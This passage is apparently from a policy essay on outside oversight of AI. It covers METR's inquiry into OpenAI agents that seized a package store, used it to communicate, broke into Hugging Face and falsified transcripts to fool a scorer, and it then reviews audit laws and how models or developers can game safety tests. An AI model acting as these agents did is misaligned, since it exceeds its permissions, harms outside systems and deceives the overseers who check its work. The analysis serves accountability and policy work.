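Someone with access to OpenAI's incident records might have noticed a warning. On 26 June an agent gained administrative control of the package store, and on 4 July heavy use by agents caused the store to fail. OpenAI paused some evaluations, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Four days later the agents broke into Hugging Face. An outside evaluator inside the company that week could have asked why agents had been using the store to communicate and whether they could do it again. But OpenAI's own staff had the same information, and an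 outsider might not have understood it better.

### What the investigators could not establish

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, far too long for three people to read. The investigators had to rely on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. METR found these agents often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

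Some errors favoured the attackers. One attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the summary, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no specific evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol was lying, but could not rule it out. METR also says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

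METR does not offer its findings as a forecast. The inquiry did not examine three questions that METR had earlier proposed for investigations of this kind: whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators did not have the main model, so they could not rerun the agents on solvable tasks, or with a clearer warning, to see what would have changed.

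The gap matters because only the training records could show whether a flawed reward had taught the agents to care so much about their scores. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth, including how training and deployment produced the motives behind them. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. Such an investigation might find a cause that a developer could remove, but it wouldn't settle what a more capable model would do.

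### Four tests of independence

Access is of limited use if the overseer cannot choose what to examine or cannot report what it finds. An overseer's independence depends partly on who pays it, who chooses the scope of its work, who may publish its findings, and who can end its access.

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the inquiry, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to do the analysis. This is probably a minor concern, because the free use helped METR produce its findings and did not depend on what METR found.

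OpenAI had much more control over the scope. It set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July when the attack on Hugging Face stopped, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. It also agreed seven questions with the investigators, including one it had requested on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. METR could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or its plans for preventing another attack.

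OpenAI could also remove any information from the published report that was not already public, except for the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, though their private report had included more than 100. In response, the investigators stated at the top of the published report that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to their conclusions. Readers therefore know whether the investigators think the omissions matter, though they still can't see what was removed.

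METR also faced a less formal pressure. It depends on good relations with AI companies, and it says it was aware that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. The inquiry was voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably have ended it at any time, but it extended the planned two-day visit to six days.

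The report still embarrassed OpenAI, so an investigation can be useful without passing all four tests. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, and OpenAI had reason to show that it was taking the attack seriously. Investigators might have less leverage over a developer if the public had never heard of the incident.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator stays inside the company, so it does not have to wait to be invited in after something has gone wrong. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed the idea, Anthropic announced an agreement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says evaluators will be able to watch models develop in training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and talk to staff. This could fill the largest gap in the Hugging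 Face inquiry, which did not extend to training. But Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for its work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer a pooled fund or government to pay in the long term. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years.

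On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, they wrote, no leading AI company should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment should depend on its findings. These conditions do not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, so Anthropic's direct funding does not necessarily breach them.

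Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic are harder to reconcile with the letter. In late 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture to help companies adopt its Claude models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the deal made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest business customers. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients use the models it will evaluate, and a damning report could hurt its sales. This does not show that its evaluators will be lenient, and Anthropic argues that Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI will help it assess the models. Still, this looks like the kind of relationship the letter is meant to exclude.

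More evaluators might help, because if two had the same access, one could notice what the other had missed or played down. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Anthropic was also discussing a trial with METR, which METR would fund itself.

METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Whether or not that criticism is fair to METR, checking only who funds an overseer can miss other ties. AI safety is a small field, and people who evaluate a company may share friends, former colleagues or donors with it.

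Anthropic's announcement leaves largely open whether the arrangement meets the other three tests. It says that embedded evaluators can report incidents and give the public a more informed account of risks, but it does not specify whether Accenture may publish something over Anthropic's objection, who would settle a disagreement about scope, or on what grounds Anthropic could end the arrangement. Evaluators with employee-like access may still have very little independence, since employees also see a great deal but usually cannot publish it.

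OpenAI's commitment is less detailed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would give outside evaluators similar access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed embedded evaluators, but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack.

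The researchers say that OpenAI's reasons for firing them were pretexts. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak says the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking confidential information, which he denies. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She says she had once needed this access for work and later could not get the IT department to remove it.

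In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. He also feared that the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR.

OpenAI denies all this. It says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The research leader also strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

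The public statements do not settle who is right. OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers did. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company referred to a further breach of trust without saying whether it had told the researchers what the breach was. He reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and that current OpenAI staff had not commented. He adds that people inside the company will speak less freely, whatever happened.

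That effect could weaken oversight even if the dismissals were justified. METR relied on OpenAI staff to explain how they had assembled the data and to find more of it, and an embedded evaluator would rely on them every day. Employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator have good reason to say as little as possible, so an evaluator can lose much of its access without anyone formally ending it. Written rules on what staff may share would reduce that risk and make real breaches easier to prove. Staff who follow the rules would also need some protection, because otherwise the company would still be the only judge of whether they had followed them.

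## Which laws and agreements provide for outside checks

A developer that invites outsiders in can usually decide what they examine and when they have to leave, but laws can limit that control. Illinois will require the largest developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, and the European Union expects outside evaluators to test the most capable models. California and New York rely mainly on safety plans and incident reports that developers write themselves. Six companies also promised to work with outside auditors in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

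| Law or agreement | Names misalignment or loss of control? | Who checks | What they must see | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Both | The European Commission, and independent evaluators the developer appoints | The model, and technical documents if the Commission asks | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on sale |
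| Illinois SB 315 | Loss of control | An auditor the developer hires | All materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Loss of control (SB 53) | State officials; verifiers the state certifies, by 2028 | Published safety plans and incident reports (SB 53) | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation (SB 53) |
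| New York RAISE Act | Loss of control | State officials | Published safety plans and incident reports | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Alignment | An auditor or evaluator the developer chooses | Not specified | No penalty specified |

### An audit of the developer's own plan

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

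From January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and must follow it. The auditor checks whether the company has done so. The Act lists topics the framework must cover, such as how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, but lets the company decide most of what to say about them. The law firm Akerman loosely compares this with federal securities law, because Illinois makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge it. The Act does not, on its face, empower the state to decide which models are good or bad.

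An auditor could therefore do everything the Act requires without ever looking at a training objective. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every training environment for exploitable rewards. The auditor can ask for the test records, and the company risks a penalty if it skipped the tests. But if the company leaves rewards out of its framework, it could train on badly flawed ones and still pass the audit.

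The auditor has a right of access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Whether the auditor can also query an unreleased model or inspect its weights depends on what "reasonably necessary" means, and the Act has no procedure for settling disagreements.

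The Act gives auditors more independence than METR had at OpenAI. The law sets the scope of the audit, so a company cannot exclude its safeguards as OpenAI did. The company pays the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing the company.

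The company must publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and information that might endanger security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why. The copy it sends to the state may omit the same material.

A critical audit report does not itself trigger a penalty. The attorney general would have to sue the company for a violation, such as failing to follow its framework or making a misleading statement about it. The maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest. The Act gives the state no power to withdraw a model because of an auditor's findings.

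### Incidents and employees

The Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk by its result. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
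- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A large developer's framework must also cover the risks of using models internally, including unreleased ones, and the possibility that a model evades oversight. The developer must send the state summaries of these risks, by default every three months. This is a sensible provision, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran a model that OpenAI had not released.

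Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. It is uncertain whether the July attack would qualify. It apparently injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so the only category that might apply is the one for a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents did falsify parts of their transcripts during a test of something else, but METR thought they were trying to fool the automated scorer, so a developer could argue in good faith that the definition does not fit.

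The Act also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This protection does not cover reports to outside auditors. An employee in a dispute like the one at OpenAI would have clearer protection for contacting the attorney general than for talking to an evaluator, although other employment law might help.

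### California and New York

California and New York use almost the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and generally within 15 days in California.

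Akerman points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its plan. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit the Illinois Act's most significant departure from the other two laws. Without an audit, the state must rely on what the developer reports, what employees disclose and what officials can find out themselves.

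In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, CIO Dive reported. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a state agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

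These laws could supply the verification that SB 53 lacks, but how much they do will depend on whether developers use the certified organisations and what standards those organisations apply. An earlier version of SB 813, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have created a commission to write two sets of standards. The minimum set would have covered compliance with California law, and the advanced set would have identified systems substantially better than the law required. The final law makes the existing Government Operations Agency responsible for certification.

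Federal rules could replace some of these state requirements. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers in California and New York can rely on a qualifying federal standard only for incident reporting. Illinois's exemption covers more of the law but is harder to obtain, because the federal standard must also match the state's requirements for risk assessment and independent audits. A federal law that required only incident reports would not qualify developers for this exemption from the Illinois audit.

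### Tests of the model in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, to assess and reduce that risk. Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a provider signs. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to a statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk.

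CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure set out in the Code's chapter on safety and security. Before releasing a model or updating it significantly, the provider identifies the risks, estimates how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always consider weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the provider must develop scenarios of how each risk could arise in practice.

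The Code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a provider is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which a provider might be able to game.

These evaluators examine what a model does, while the Illinois auditors examine whether the company kept its promises. An evaluator could discover that a model cheats on long tasks even if the company had followed every procedure.

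The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a provider that refuses. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times Illinois's maximum for a first violation. The actual fine could be smaller, but a possible fine of that size is harder to treat as a routine cost.

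The AI Act also deals directly with training objectives. Annex XI requires a provider's technical documentation to include, where applicable, what it designed the model to optimise for, which is the proxy objective in the argument examined here. The Commission can request this information. The description might still reveal little, because developers train current models on many separate tasks, each with its own scoring. A statement that the model optimises for human preferences and correct answers could be accurate without revealing any faulty reward. The Commission would probably have to use its wider powers to find one.

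### What the White House accord commits companies to

President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces its four main commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

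The accord covers the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. An auditor could reasonably take this to include checking whether training is teaching a model to game its rewards. But the auditor's stated task is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. If the company has no control for faulty rewards, the auditor may have nothing to assess. The accord also does not specify what the auditor may see or whether it may publish its findings.

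The accord also does not create a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Developers choose their own auditors, as Londono (2026) points out in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might pursue a company that broke its commitments. That would give the accord some legal force, though the commission could more easily show that a company had hired no auditor than that it had hired a lenient one.

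On 3 December 2026, administration officials and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls a month later, by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees meet by then. The accord is separate from the government's work on testing models before release, which was part of the background to the August meeting with developers that Nolan described in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

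### The reasons lawmakers gave

The EU came closest to giving misspecification as a reason. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the explanation before its legal provisions, mentions unintended problems of control related to a model's alignment with human intent, which could cover misgeneralisation as well as misspecification. The recital also lists weapons and cyberattacks. In a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the Commission gave chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk.

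The Illinois Act has no findings or statement of purpose. It refers to reinforcement learning only in counting such training toward the computing threshold. At the signing, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, which governments had made safer without banning them. His remarks, reported by the Daily Herald, resemble Russell's analogy with other industries but do not mention the objectives of AI systems. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly does contain findings about catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A misspecified objective might count as a malfunction, but the findings don't name it.

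Others gave political or practical reasons. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who sponsored SB 813, said California had to assess AI risks because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so", according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a diplomatic statement of 10 November, argues for cooperation on the grounds that advanced models cross national borders and that no state or company can manage all the risks alone.

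The White House accord begins with the aim that companies' technology "behaves as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is close to the idea of an intended objective, though the accord seems to mean the company's intentions rather than the public's. More specifically, it aims to keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording with recent disclosures that models had accessed outside systems.

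Misspecification was at most a small part of the stated case for these measures. Lawmakers mostly named harms that a misspecified objective might help cause, alongside misuse such as weapons development. This approach lets a regulator respond to a dangerous model without first proving how it became dangerous.

Rules about catastrophes can miss the slower failures that Rudner and Toner thought should concern policymakers most. A model that gave millions of people slightly flattering advice would probably never cause a single incident on the scale that Illinois specifies. The EU's attention to harmful manipulation might cover some such cases, but an ordinary reward that favours pleasing answers over accurate ones could still do a good deal of harm before anyone classified it as a systemic risk.

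## Audits and rules as misspecified objectives

Laws that provide for outside checks also rely on proxies, such as computing thresholds, benchmark scores and safety plans that developers write themselves. A developer may be able to satisfy all of these without making its systems safe. If optimising a proxy can defeat the proxy's purpose in a model, it can presumably do so in a law too. This casts doubt on step 5, the claim that outsiders can detect or limit the problem.

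### Legal rules as proxies

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, applies the concept of misspecification to law. The purpose of a legal rule is often hard to write down, so lawmakers instead use proxies that people can recognise or measure. The paper defines governance misspecification as a legal rule relying "unsuccessfully" on such proxies. This is narrower than the earlier definition for AI systems, because a rule can differ from its purpose and still serve it well. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an order to drive safely.

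A rule can cover too much or too little. In 2011 Nevada defined "autonomous vehicle" so broadly that the term included ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace the law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 was too narrow. It forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down before they completed a circuit. According to the paper, the system complied with the treaty because an object is not in orbit until it has gone round at least once. The system also allowed the Soviet Union to attack from space without alerting the American early warning system. The United States eventually extended its warning system to detect such missiles, and in 1979 the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that explicitly covered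 them.

American limits on computer exports failed without anyone looking for a loophole. In the 1990s, the US government wanted to keep powerful computers from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by the number of operations a machine could theoretically perform per second. The limit was 195 million in 1991. Commercial computers improved so quickly that the government raised it six times by the end of 2000, to 85 billion. By then buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on a single machine could achieve the purpose. The government still kept such limits until 2006.

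The paper advises lawmakers to avoid proxies where they can, and otherwise to acknowledge that they are using one and state the rule's purpose in its text. It also advises them to review the rule regularly and be able to change it quickly. The paper notes, however, that agencies often treat reviews as box-checking, and that there is little evidence on whether statements of purpose help.

A rule change can come late even when it takes effect quickly. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. A year later, the department extended the restrictions to those versions and waived the usual waiting period so that the change took effect within a week.

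These cases show how rules fail, but not how often. The paper says rules about new technology are frequently misspecified, but it describes a handful of failures and does not count the rules that worked.

### Tests and thresholds for AI

A model optimised to pass a safety test or satisfy a monitor may game it, like the systems Dharna and colleagues describe, and pass without being safe.

Developers can also tune a model to an evaluation they know about. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard for generative AI that requires developers to compile at least 500 test questions that their model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In sampling, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Using both sets is sensible, because a model that refused everything would fail. But a developer that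 writes its own questions could choose ones its model already handles well, or train the model on them. The model might then pass and still answer a dangerous question in unfamiliar wording. A developer could do this without intending to deceive anyone, since training a model on examples of what it should refuse is also an ordinary way to make it safer.

Computing thresholds are a proxy for dangerous ability. A 2023 US executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but Illinois uses the same figure. The number of operations is easy to check, but its relation to danger changes as training methods improve. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that the cost of training a model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. If the computing needed for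 a given ability halved every year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in three years by an exempt model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵.

The paper also predicts that thresholds will become too broad, because falling costs will bring more developers above them. This is less convincing, since cheaper training does not make a model harmless. The threshold would be too broad only if such models stopped posing a serious risk, perhaps because defences had improved.

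The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would make the drift hard to correct. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as referred to committee on 23 July. The bill also sets the threshold at about 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official would have to review the threshold at least every two years, taking account of improvements in algorithms, but could only raise it, even though better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

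Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but wants the official to be able to move the threshold either way. He would also cover any model that scores high enough on designated benchmarks. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would then have a reason to make its model score badly, although it would also want customers to know how capable the model was. Using both triggers would help, because a developer would have to stay below both to be exempt.

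The bill's strictest duties apply only to developers that have earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. King also notes that a company that spent far more than $10 billion before selling anything would be exempt.

### A market for auditors

Much of the dispute over whether oversight can resist gaming is about who should employ the auditors. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (who co-wrote OpenAI's post about the boat race and now works at Anthropic) propose "regulatory markets", in which governments would decide what outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. A regulator might write rules, test models or build software to monitor a company's systems, and the government would revoke its licence if the outcomes were poor.

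Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that leaving the details to industry lets companies make choices that belong to the public. They propose a market of licensed private regulators, which would attract engineers and investment to regulation. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, because each must achieve the required outcomes to keep its licence. A government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and each regulator would have a reason to expose a rival that cheated.

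Fathom, a non-profit, promotes a version in which the licensed bodies are called independent verification organisations. Fathom says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that these organisations should examine the models with their own methods, as well as check that companies do what they claim. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield (2026) add in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about the summer's break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. That fits Anthropic's case but is not quite true of OpenAI's, since Hugging Face disclosed that attack first. Freedman and Hadfield also expect independent verification to give insurers a trusted basis for assessing catastrophic risk.

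In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece from July 2026, the policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that such a market would reward lenient verifiers. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. The ratings stopped reflecting the risks because an agency that refused would lose business immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away and never large enough to threaten its survival.

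Scholl thinks the incentives could be worse for AI than for buildings. People who buy a building usually want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down, but some buyers of AI systems might prefer a lenient verifier, since much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Verifiers would then do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price.

Hadfield and Clark see the rating agencies as a warning about lax government. The agencies were shielded from liability for their errors, and the government did not formally oversee their work. Scholl points out that the government had certified them, but certification without supervision would have given them little reason to be accurate.

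The FRONTIER Act would fix only one of the two faults that Hadfield and Clark identify. The Commerce Department would supervise verifiers and could revoke their licences. But a licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This immunity may be justified, because few firms would accept work that could expose them to unlimited claims, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main deterrent.

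An invented example shows how strong that deterrent would have to be. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth $20 million to the verifier, and losing its licence would cost the verifier $200 million. Leniency is profitable unless it raises the chance of losing the licence by at least 10 percentage points. If the government revokes the licence only after a catastrophe, and leniency makes a catastrophe 1 percentage point more likely, the expected penalty is just $2 million.

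The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Scholl describes a voluntary scheme, while Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, as it would be for the largest developers under the FRONTIER Act. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification. The bill would nevertheless require each of the largest developers to hire a verifier and let them choose among competing ones. King defends this arrangement by saying that no developer will want a verifier known to be slow or incompetent. That is probably true, but a thorough verifier may also be slow.

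### Ways to make gaming harder

A government could keep its tests secret and change them often. Developers could not then train on the exact questions, though they could still learn about a test from repeated results. Suppose a secret test samples 100 tasks, and a model passes if it fails at most one. A model that fails 5 percent of the tasks in the pool has about a 4 percent chance of passing. If its developer can submit 20 equally unsafe versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 53 percent. Limiting the number of attempts, or counting all of them, would prevent this. Secrecy also makes it harder for developers to know what the law requires of them, and outsiders cannot criticise a test they have not seen. New tests make gaming slower and more expensive, but any test covers only what its designers thought to include.

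Assigning the verifier would more directly address the fault that Scholl describes. If a public body chose the verifier and paid it from a levy on all developers, no developer could reward leniency with more work. This would largely stop developers from shopping for a favourable result, though other ties could still compromise the verifier's independence. It also would not improve the standard the verifier applies, so a verifier with a bad test would pass the same unsafe model whether it was assigned or hired by the developer.

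Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. He doesn't give evidence for this, and the problem seems avoidable. The public body could give more work to verifiers whose findings held up when someone else repeated the assessment. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy instead of price and speed, and accuracy matters more for safety. This would require enough repeat assessments to compare the verifiers fairly.

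Competition may be weak anyway, because very few companies build the most capable models. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. Assigning verifiers to companies would be most valuable in this situation, because a verifier with only one or two clients could not easily afford to lose one.

The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* gives a different reason for private verifiers, which is that the necessary tests don't exist yet. That is a good reason to pay specialists to invent them, but not a reason to let developers choose which specialist assesses their models.

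A government can judge verifiers by outcomes where failures are common enough to count. This seems like the most complete answer to Goodhart's law, since a government that could measure what it wanted would not need a proxy. Hadfield and Clark use the example of self-driving cars, where a government could compare the accident rates of companies under different regulators and soon identify a lenient regulator.

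Catastrophes are too rare for oversight to rely on measuring outcomes. For the risk that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark instead suggest that a panel of experts judge whether a verifier's tests justify high confidence that a model can resist the best known attacks. This is reasonable, but it makes the experts' opinion of the tests the new proxy.

The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is close to the intended objective, so it leaves little room for misspecification, but, like an order to drive safely, it is hard to enforce. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved fell short of the standard, even without a disaster, but someone would first have to show that they had fallen short.

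Smaller incidents could provide more data. A regulator could count the break-ins and losses of control at each verifier's clients. But if verifiers lost business whenever a client reported an incident, verifiers and clients would both have a reason to hide incidents. The count would be useful only if the regulator could find incidents itself and punished concealment more severely than the incidents themselves.

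Checking the auditors is more promising because it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a new assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. In the numerical example, suppose a repeat assessment detects leniency half the time, and a verifier caught this way loses its licence. Checking one report in ten gives a lenient verifier a 5 percent chance of losing its licence, which is too low to deter leniency. Checking one in four raises the chance to 12.5 percent, which is enough.

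The bill also requires verifiers to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. A developer therefore could not hide a bad report and look for a better one, as a bank could with a disappointing rating, though it could still choose a verifier it expected to be lenient. A verifier would keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This rule rewards candour, but it might also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness and so obscure the serious ones.

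The threat of losing a licence must also be credible. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. If only three organisations could assess the most capable models, a government might hesitate to close one. Hadfield and Clark note that the aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing properly on the 737 MAX. Checks on auditors can greatly reduce gaming, but only while somebody pays for them and is prepared to act on the results.

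Regular revision is the remedy closest to the theorem on revising proxies, which requires whoever revises the proxy to notice in time what it omits. Raising the limit on computer exports kept it up to date for a while, but once buyers could link small machines together, the government needed to measure something else. Fathom welcomes the FRONTIER Act partly because, it says, the bill does not fix a single testing method in law. Verifiers would have to explain how their methods would keep pace with the technology and could lose their licences if the methods became obsolete. This should make revision faster than requiring Congress to amend a list of tests, but it cannot guarantee that anyone will notice a new danger before it causes harm.

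### How much the objection proves

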